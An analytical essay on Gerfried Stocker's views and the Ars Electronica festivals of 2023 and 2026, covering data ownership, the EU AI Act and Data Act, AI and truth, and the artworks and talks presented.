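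The farmer is in the same position as the writer whose text trains a chatbot, because each supplies data that is worth little alone and someone else sells what is made by combining it. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives the farmer more help. People who use connected machines can get the data they generate free of charge, and the manufacturer needs a contract with them to use data that is not personal. But access to one tractor's data does not give a farmer a share in a forecast built from the data of thousands of tractors.

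The staff also explain that by autonomization Stocker means leaving decisions to computer systems, whereas automation means using computers to do existing work faster and more efficiently. They expect economic pressure to weaken human control over these decisions, although companies always insist that the systems only assist and that humans decide. A bank clerk with two minutes for each loan application, for example, can overrule the software but will rarely do so. The staff also mention plans at Ford for a car whose maker can shut down some of its functions when the owner misses a payment, and patents for cars that would drive themselves back to the dealer or the bank.

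In his April statement, Stocker applies the word to the making of knowledge and content. By 2026, its sense of handing over decisions had become more pressing. In *Zukunft beginnt* (2026), Ars Electronica's press office announced a museum exhibit on AI agents that write software, answer email and book tickets for their users.

### Oversight from outside

When Todd mentioned Facebook's oversight board, Stocker said that the ethics boards of Facebook, Google and OpenAI were not even a joke, "because it's such a bad joke". He thought their members could be useful advisers to managers and developers, but that only an institution outside a company could oversee it, just as a parliament oversees a government from outside.

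In November 2023, for example, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The board had much more power than an ethics committee, but it still could not resist pressure from the company's staff and investors.

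Stocker also disagreed with people who told him that strict oversight would make business impossible. Inspectors check restaurants, supermarkets and food stands every day, and carmakers have to meet a long list of requirements before they can export a car to Europe, yet both industries do well. He thought the rules even help them, because customers will only buy lunch from a stranger if they trust that it won't make them sick.

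He is right that regulation and profit can go together, but the comparison with food makes regulating AI look easier than it is. A food inspector can test for salmonella and knows what result is acceptable. People who test AI models have far fewer agreed measures, and a model may behave well in a test and badly in use. Regulation also burdens smaller companies. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a white paper that draws on interviews, describes how small and medium-sized firms struggle to tell which rules apply to them when the EU's AI Act overlaps with laws on medical devices, machinery or finance. This is a good argument for clearer rules, but not for leaving oversight to the companies.

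### The draft AI Act

The AI Act was still a draft when Stocker spoke to Todd. He said the EU wanted it both to protect people and to keep Europe from losing its chance to compete. He said lawmakers had been making good progress until excitement over ChatGPT forced them in many ways to start again, and that big companies had strongly influenced the result. "We are not very happy with how it went so far", he said, but he also called it an important first step.

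He liked the limits on face recognition in public places and thought the authorities should need a good reason and a court's permission to use it. The final Act, which came into force in August 2024, is close to this. It bans the police from using live face recognition in public except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally requires a court or an independent authority to approve each use beforehand.

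Stocker's main complaint was that lawmakers found it easier to write rules for the technology than for the companies and people who develop it and decide how to apply it. This fits his long-held view that technology changes the world through the way people use it, a point Estorick used in *Frontier Fears* to introduce an interview about the 2017 festival. But the complaint is not quite fair to the Act, which sorts AI systems by risk but places the duties on the companies that provide or use them. The Act mostly does not address these companies' market power, which the EU regulates through another law, the Digital Markets Act. On 6 September 2023, the day the festival opened, the European Commission named the first six companies subject to that law's strictest rules.

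Other critics think the Act already places too many demands on companies. Finger argues in the journal Intereconomics that Europe concentrated on concerns and security while American companies concentrated on growth, and that the Act makes it harder for European businesses to compete. It may well do so now, but it cannot explain how European businesses fell behind, since OpenAI released ChatGPT almost two years before the Act came into force, and the Act also applies to American companies that sell in Europe.

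### An ingredient list for AI

In Ars Electronica's *Fakes, conspiracies & the role of AI systems*, Stocker says that Europe has made companies state the exact amount of every substance in every supermarket product without driving them out of business. He argues that it should therefore also be possible to make AI systems "transparent about the methods used to generate their data results".

He overstates what food companies have to disclose. EU law makes them list ingredients in order of weight, but they need to give a percentage only in certain cases, such as the strawberries in strawberry yogurt, and they do not have to publish the recipe. This makes his idea more practical, because it answers the companies' objection that transparency would give away their trade secrets.

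The AI Act now contains something similar. Companies that provide general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. In its July 2025 template, the Commission asks them to name the main public datasets and the websites from which they collected the most content, generally the top 10% of domains. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. The Commission does not ask for individual works.

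In June 2025, *Addressing Questions Over Europe's AI Act, Digital Sovereignty, and More* (Jahangir, 2025) described reports that the Commission was considering delaying the Act because of pressure from industry and the American government, and difficulties with technical standards. That November, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. The duty to publish a summary still took effect for new models in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce this duty with fines since August 2026, and companies with older models have until August 2027 to comply.

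The strongest objection to the comparison is that an ingredient list helps shoppers predict how a food will affect them. Someone with a nut allergy can avoid a product that lists hazelnuts, but nobody can read a list of websites and predict whether a model will give a false answer about a medicine. A laboratory can also check a food label by analyzing the food, while outsiders usually cannot reconstruct a model's training data from the model.

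Stocker could reply that the list is useful to other readers. A newspaper can see whether a company took large amounts of text from its site, and a researcher can see which languages or countries are missing. This would support his argument about ownership, because people can hardly claim a share of something if they don't know they contributed to it. His restaurant inspectors are the better model for safety, since they check the kitchen as well as the menu.

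### Ownership and regulation since the festival

By 2025, Stocker had come to defend the AI Act. In an interview before that year's festival, Ars Electronica asked him whether the act could help build the "digital immune system" he had called for. He said it was the best answer available, and perhaps the only one, though far from perfect. He compared it to traffic, which works because drivers know they will lose their license if they keep running red lights. He said Europe would never collect the most data or build the fastest systems, but it could make products that people trusted, which he considered a competitive advantage.

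Here he repeats his food argument, with more confidence in the lawmakers. Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's commissioner for human rights, took a similar view that summer in the Council's *Regulation is crucial for responsible AI* (2025). He said that human rights, originally a means of holding states accountable, must now also govern the "immense power held by private tech companies".

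Stocker was still worried about corporate power in April 2025, when he wrote in a signed statement of technology corporations "with their own feudal spheres of power" that evade state regulation in many areas. He did not use the term "digital socialism" in that statement. The festival's texts that year put more emphasis on European independence. Ars Electronica's *Who is shaping our digital future?* (2025), which does not name Stocker as its author, states that American and Chinese companies control over 90% of AI data centers. It concludes that laws alone are not enough and that Europe needs its own infrastructure.

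However, a European data center is not necessarily public, and a European company could keep the profits just as an American one does. Ars Electronica's *Negotiating Humanity* (2026) announced a conference at that year's festival on whether digital sovereignty was leading Europe to a shared public infrastructure or to the "militarized arsenal" of a new authoritarianism. The festival program also covered the hidden human labor that trains AI. In its March announcement, Ars Electronica's press office had explained Stocker's theme as a struggle to shape technology democratically and fairly instead of leaving it to profit and the power of platforms.

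According to the 2026 theme text, quoted in Human x AI Europe's *Ars Electronica at 30* (2026), the World Wide Web succeeded because its software was free for everyone, including startups and large corporations. The next question in the text is how people can avoid "repeating the same mistakes" with AI. The Web is a reason to doubt that free access will be enough, because its inventors gave it away and a few companies still ended up controlling much of what people do on it.

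## What did the festival show and debate?

### Who chose what

Stocker set the theme, but other people chose most of what visitors saw and heard. According to the credits in Stocker and Jandl, Martin Honzik was chief curatorial officer and Christl Baur was head of the festival. An agency called The Catalysts helped curate the second and third days of the main symposium, and Meinhard Lukas, the rector of JKU, helped curate the university's program. Independent juries awarded the prizes. In its press kit of 28 August, Ars Electronica counted 3,176 Prix Ars Electronica entries from 98 countries, and 19 of those entries went on show.

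The works and talks at the festival are not statements of Stocker's views. Funding also affected the program. The theme exhibition, "(Co)Owning More-than-Truth", came out of More-than-Planet, an environmental project with European Union funding.

### The theme exhibition

The exhibition filled the basement of POSTCITY and its Cold War bunker with 35 works. The press release of 6 September describes each work (Ars Electronica, 2023), and ten of the descriptions mention AI or ChatGPT. At least 12 works concern ecology, or 16 on a generous count that includes a space suit for people and their microbes. Only two works belong to both groups. One is Michel Winterberg's *Melting*, in which parts from computer cooling systems make ice on a metal plate and then suddenly melt it, as a comment on the internet's energy use.

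The festival showed more about forests, soil and water than about ChatGPT. This fits Stocker's statement in April that climate change was an even greater reason than digital technology for a new social contract, but the environmental funding is probably the simpler explanation.

In the catalogue, the curators treat truths as "a human construct". They go further than Stocker, who insisted on hard facts, and further than several of the works. The Slovenian group Spektr Z presented sensor data that its mobile laboratory had collected during the Karst wildfires of 2022. Vladan Joler, Felix Stalder and Gordan Savičić mapped what it takes to bring the northern bald ibis back to Europe, from GPS trackers to money. People have raised the number of wild birds from zero to almost 200. The population needs at least 357 to sustain itself, and whether it has that many does not depend on anyone's perspective.

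### An oracle, a voice and a contest

Agnes Meyer-Brandis built an oracle that can only answer yes or no. It consists of small chips with channels less than a millimeter wide that spell out questions in handwriting. Polymer-coated droplets, of a kind biologists use to study cell membranes, flow through the channels. At the end of each question they turn toward either YES or NO, then continue to the next question. Scientists supplied most of the questions for the first version, such as whether they would finish their work before lunch. For the seventh version, Meyer-Brandis asked ChatGPT what unanswered questions it had. Its questions included "are you wearing socks right now?", and she later gave it the droplets' answers.

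This is a good joke about the "super magic truth machines" that Stocker complained of, because a droplet's turn has nothing to do with the meaning of a question about socks. It is a little unfair to chatbots, since their answers usually do relate to what the question means.

In *La Verdad* ("The Truth"), Cecilia Vilca used AI to create an artificial Keiko Fujimori who answers real testimony and acknowledges the truth. In 2021 Fujimori was running for president of Peru for the third time. Vilca took recordings of her speeches, cleaned up the sound and the transcripts, and used them to train a text-to-speech program, which learned how Fujimori pronounces written words and could then read any new text in her voice. Vilca wrote the text in response to the testimony Liz Rojas Valdez gave at a public hearing of Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission in 2002. Rojas Valdez's mother had disappeared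 in 1991, when Fujimori's father, Alberto, was president.

Vilca's purpose is sympathetic, but she has made a deepfake confession, and Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment suggests that labeling it as a deepfake may not be enough to protect the person shown confessing. The work also depends on a real politician and a real disappearance, so it is not a manufactured reality in Stocker's sense.

In *Massive Binaries*, Andy Gracie compares the merger of two neutron stars, the extremely dense remains of exploded stars, to the clash between polarized political beliefs. The merger sends out gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space that physicists have to pick out of a great deal of noise. Gracie connects the two collisions through AI, which he presents both as a tool for improving information and as something that erases truth and meaning. The comparison is imperfect because physicists at different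 observatories can compare their measurements and agree that two stars have merged, while two political camps may not have any source of evidence they both trust. Stocker was worried about this lack of a common authority.

Sebastian Schmieg's *Prompt Battle Training Station* was more cheerful. Visitors practiced writing prompts, the typed instructions for an AI generator. Schmieg and Florian A. Schmidt had developed the original *Prompt Battle* with design students in Dresden as a contest to get the best results out of a generator. The festival also held a live battle, and the recording listed by Ars Electronica (2023) lasts more than an hour. Stocker didn't think pressing a few buttons was enough to make art, and it may be more accurate to treat prompting as a game, as Schmieg and Schmidt did.

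### Disinformation without generative AI

*Eco-Bot.Net* dates from the 2021 UN climate conference, a year before ChatGPT. The artist Barnaby Francis, who works as Bill Posters, made it with Robert Del Naja of the band Massive Attack and the businessman Dale Vince. It collects posts and advertisements from Facebook, Instagram and Twitter in which companies exaggerate how green they are or spread falsehoods about the climate. It publishes the data, including whom the advertisers targeted. Once the claims are checked, automated accounts add public warnings to the posts.

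The project supports what Stocker said about lobbies and big industry. *What Remains*, a game for the original Nintendo console by the group Iodine Dynamics, covers an earlier period. Its plot is based on real campaigns of the 1980s in which companies tried to delay environmental regulation. Players learn the companies' methods and how to resist them. Both works explain, without reference to manufactured realities, how people came to believe things that weren't true.

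In *Collectivize Facebook*, the artist Jonas Staal and the lawyer Jan Fermon invited visitors to read an indictment of the company and become co-claimants before the two filed it with the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva. They call Facebook's users "neo-feudal data workers", much as Stocker called the management of knowledge neo-feudal. They demand legal recognition of Facebook as a public domain and the transfer of its ownership to its users, then about three billion people.

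Staal and Fermon reject nationalization in favor of a cooperative across borders, which addresses the fear of a government controlling what people read. Their proposal makes specific what Stocker left vague. But the Human Rights Council cannot order a change in a company's ownership, and the catalogue text does not explain how three billion owners would make decisions. The indictment works better as a way to get visitors to ask why users have no say than as a lawsuit.

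### Prizewinners and a robot on stage

Winnie Soon won the Golden Nica, the top award of the Prix, in the AI and life art category for *Unerasable Characters*, a series about censorship. It uses posts that disappeared from the Chinese platform Weibo but were saved by researchers at the University of Hong Kong. Stocker concentrated on the flood of material that machines can produce, but censorship can mislead people just as well, because someone who sees only the remaining posts may conclude that nobody disagrees.

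The African initiative Masakhane received an honorary mention in the same category and won the Ars Electronica Award for Digital Humanity. Its members develop their own language technology for Africa, where people speak more than 2,000 languages and translation programs cover few of them well. This poor coverage is a practical example of Stocker's complaint that the authority of interpretation lies in rich countries. If a chatbot works properly only in the languages of those countries, people elsewhere have to ask their questions in a language other than their own.

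*Uncanny Valley*, by Stefan Kaegi and the theater collective Rimini Protokoll, had five performances. The performer is a humanoid robot built to look like the German writer Thomas Melle. JKU announced that it had invited the production, and the university asked whether a robot can convincingly portray a human on stage. In the press kit, Ars Electronica's press office focused more on the right to the original. Melle agreed to be copied and worked on the play, which first appeared in 2018, whereas Fujimori had no such choice. Together, the two works suggest that consent matters at least as much as the quality of the imitation.

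### A new renaissance?

The main symposium ran from 7 to 9 September. The organizers called the first day "The Next Renaissance" and hoped that science, technology and art would together change how people live. In *Who Owns the World?*, the artist and filmmaker Hito Steyerl (2023) said she would "rather pass". She pointed out that the historical Renaissance was also a time of colonialism, genocide, witch hunts, magical thinking and rule by oligarchs, and that much of this was more contemporary than one might hope.

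Steyerl's objection also applies to Stocker's comparison with the Enlightenment. He described how science took over from the church, but the people who gained that authority did not share it with everybody. Her objection conflicts less with his politics, since he also warns, when he talks of neo-feudal knowledge, that a modern technology can come with an old kind of rule.

Steyerl later appeared on Art Is Not Thing's *Data Lords*, a podcast episode about data. In their description of the episode, the producers write that the supposed extraction of data is increasingly turning out to be a form of production. This complicates Stocker's term "raw material", which implies that data is already there to be taken. Much of the data behind AI exists because companies design services that record people's behavior, or pay workers to create and label examples.

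Karen Hao, a journalist who covers AI, spoke about those workers. The program text for her keynote compares the industry to European colonialism, except that companies now capture behavior, data and labor instead of land. She focuses on labor and says the industry seeks out workers in countries in crisis to cut costs further. One could object that people choose these jobs, while colonized people had no choice, but Hao would presumably reply that a choice made during an economic collapse is not very free.

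Her argument exposes a gap in digital socialism. If everyone on earth received an equal share of AI's profits, a woman who labels violent images for a dollar or two an hour would get no more than anyone else, and her working conditions would stay the same.

On the second day the speakers discussed the ownership of nature, including the deep sea and outer space. Mordecai Ogada, a Kenyan ecologist, gave a talk called "Ownership of narratives". In *The Big Conservation Lie* (2016), he and John Mbaria argued that Western organizations control the story of African wildlife and leave Africans out of it. Such control is interpretive authority in Stocker's sense, although it doesn't involve AI.

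### Scheidler on technology and monopoly

Fabian Scheidler's keynote on the third day, *Technology, Power, and Truth*, came closer to Stocker's position on ownership than any other talk discussed here. Scheidler, a German journalist and author, argued that power and property determine which inventions people develop. Heron of Alexandria described a simple steam engine about 2,000 years ago, but ancient societies had little use for it. Steam engines became useful in Britain once wood had become scarce and industry needed coal.

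He told the history of media in the same way. Rulers in Mesopotamia first used writing to organize trade and slavery, and the biblical prophets used it to criticize kings only much later. Printing became a tool of revolution in the 18th century, when it was cheap. The rotary press of the 1870s was so expensive that only the rich could buy one, and press barons such as William Randolph Hearst in America and Alfred Hugenberg in Germany followed. The internet also began as a decentralized network, and a few companies came to control it.

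Some of Scheidler's details are shaky. He said there were 300,000 copies of the *Hammer of Witches*, but historians know of only about 30 editions, at a time when a normal printing was 1,000 copies. The pattern he described still seems right, and it improves on Stocker's remarks about printing. Stocker used the printing press to warn against pessimism, while Scheidler explained when a new medium helps ordinary people and when it doesn't. Listeners can apply his explanation to AI by checking how much it costs to take part and who can afford it.

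Scheidler shared Stocker's fears about truth but thought the problem began much earlier. He thought that disinformation aimed at individuals would destroy the shared public sphere in which others can challenge it. But he also recalled that, before the Iraq war, the New York Times had reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. "It's not bad AI versus our good old media", he said. This is a problem for Stocker, who wanted trusted institutions and named the BBC as one, but it doesn't refute him. The New York Times admitted in 2004 that its coverage had not been rigorous enough, and readers can hold a newspaper to account in a way that they can't with an anonymous fake.

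Scheidler also used the term "digital socialism", to mean breaking up the big technology companies and putting key digital infrastructure into public ownership, as a commons that neither companies nor states control. He also wanted a ban on AI chatbots, whereas Stocker hoped to make the technology available to everyone.

His reason was partly ecological. He said the energy use of digital technology was growing by about 6% a year, which means it doubles every 12 years and grows tenfold in 40. That rate now looks too low for data centers. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency projects data centers will double their electricity use by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. Stocker did not ask in his statement whether giving everyone AI would make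 climate change worse.

### Conversation as a remedy

Deb Roy, who directs the Center for Constructive Communication at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was more hopeful about AI. According to his center's summary of his keynote, he proposed new digital networks that combine generative AI with human conversation. An exhibit called *Collective Echos* showed what this could look like. Small groups talk about their lives with a facilitator. Software then helps people find patterns across many such conversations, and visitors can listen to the recorded stories behind those patterns.

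Roy shared Stocker's concern about the loss of a common reality, but he wanted people to learn to listen to each other again, while Stocker looked for institutions they could ask. Like Stocker's practice with ambiguity, listening does little to settle questions of fact. The people who sign up for a moderated conversation are also probably not the ones who most need it, and software that looks for common patterns may overlook an unusual but important story.

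Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemocracyNext, led a workshop on citizens' assemblies with Roy's center. In these assemblies, ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, study a question and recommend a policy. Chwalisz also sat on a panel about the future of democracy with the political scientist Sarah Kreps, Lukas and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. AC Coppens moderated the panel, according to Catalysts' *Ars Electronica*.

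Tang was known for using Polis, a program in which people vote on each other's short statements about a political issue. The software sorts the voters into groups with similar opinions and highlights the statements that win support in every group. Both methods offer an alternative to Stocker's choice between a trusted institution and the loudest voice. People trust the result because they can see how others arrived at it. On questions of fact, however, a citizens' assembly still depends on experts, so people still have to decide which experts to trust.

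### The end of truth?

Kreps also gave a keynote on the third day, titled "End of Truth?". Ars Electronica announced it as a talk about the opportunities and risks of generative AI for political representation. Her own research illustrates the risk. In *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation*, Kreps and Kriner (2023) sent more than 7,000 American state legislators about 32,000 emails, some written by people and others by GPT-3, an older language model. The legislators answered the GPT-3 emails only about two percentage points less often.

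The danger here is that politicians no longer know what their citizens think, which differs from Stocker's worry that citizens would no longer know what is true about the world. The press office raised a similar concern on the opening day, when it warned that politics guided by sentiment and opinion polls could become a "policy for machines instead of for people". Lukas gave a short talk at the festival on "The Generated Public Opinion".

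Nina Jankowicz, an American disinformation researcher, and Marta Peirano, a Spanish journalist, discussed what humans can do against misinformation. The new authorities that Stocker wanted are hard to create, because people who already distrust an institution are unlikely to accept its help in deciding whom to trust. Jankowicz knew this difficulty from experience. In 2022 the American government put her in charge of a board to coordinate its work on disinformation. Critics called it a "Ministry of Truth", and the government suspended it after about three weeks.

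The philosopher Cailin O'Connor took part in another panel, "(What) can I believe?". In *The Misinformation Age* (2019), she and James Owen Weatherall use mathematical models to show how false beliefs can spread among people who all reason sensibly. For example, if scientists run many small studies of a harmful product, some will suggest by chance that it is safe, and a company can publicize only those. This shows how a "collective synchronization of perception" can work. Better software for detecting fakes would not stop it, because every published result is real.

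Visitors could also test how susceptible they were to misinformation and, in a 45-minute session, learn tools and techniques for exposing fakes. Stocker doubted that such skills would be enough on their own.

### Wikipedia and a European chatbot

Ars Electronica announced Jimmy Wales, the co-founder of Wikipedia, as keynote speaker at the opening on 6 September. He suited the theme because Wikipedia's volunteers rely on published sources rather than claiming to own the truth. They require a reliable source for what they write, and anyone can look it up and change the article. A nonprofit foundation runs the site, and the text is free to reuse. Wikipedia is perhaps the best existing example of the commonwealth of knowledge that Stocker had in mind, and AI companies have used it heavily to train their models. This part of the opening was for invited guests only, while the second part, with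 four live performances, was open to the public.

For "Next Truth Prediction", JKU's researchers gave visitors a crash course in how chatbots work, in direct response to the confusion that had bothered Stocker. JKU's *Quo vadis, AI?* (2023) also mentions a dystopian puppet show about AI. Sepp Hochreiter's institute moved its laboratory to POSTCITY and presented its work on a European alternative to ChatGPT. In the 1990s, Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had developed LSTM, a type of neural network that can retain information while processing a long sequence. Hochreiter was now extending it for use in chatbots.

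Lukas argued that without their own research Europeans would be "merely passengers" and could not influence whether their values survive. This supports Stocker's point about control, but a chatbot developed in Europe can be just as wrong as an American one.

### Truth at the 2026 festival

The 2026 festival, "Negotiating Humanity", returned to the subject. POSTCITY was no longer available, and the organizers split the theme exhibition into three parts in the city center. According to a preview in the newspaper Vorarlberger Nachrichten, one was a new "Festival Walk" through eight unusual places, with questions about "truths" and constructed realities. Another, at the Lentos art museum, showed prizewinning works on geopolitical crises, climate change, perception and what the organizers called techno-capitalist progress.

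The University of Arts Linz set up containers on the main square for its project "Flood the Zone with Courage". The title reverses a phrase from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, who wanted to "flood the zone" with so much rubbish that the media could not cope. Stocker had feared a similar tsunami of invented material from AI, but Bannon's method does not require AI. Together with JKU's Circus of Knowledge and the campaign group Attac, the university offered workshops and protest performances in which visitors could practice dealing with conflict. Its rector, Brigitte Hütter, said things might get heated.

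More than 2,500 people took guided tours of the festival, according to News.at. Veronika Liebl, the festival's managing director, said that the walk had been well received. She took this as encouragement to keep bringing art and science to places where people meet every day, including those where they shop and pray.
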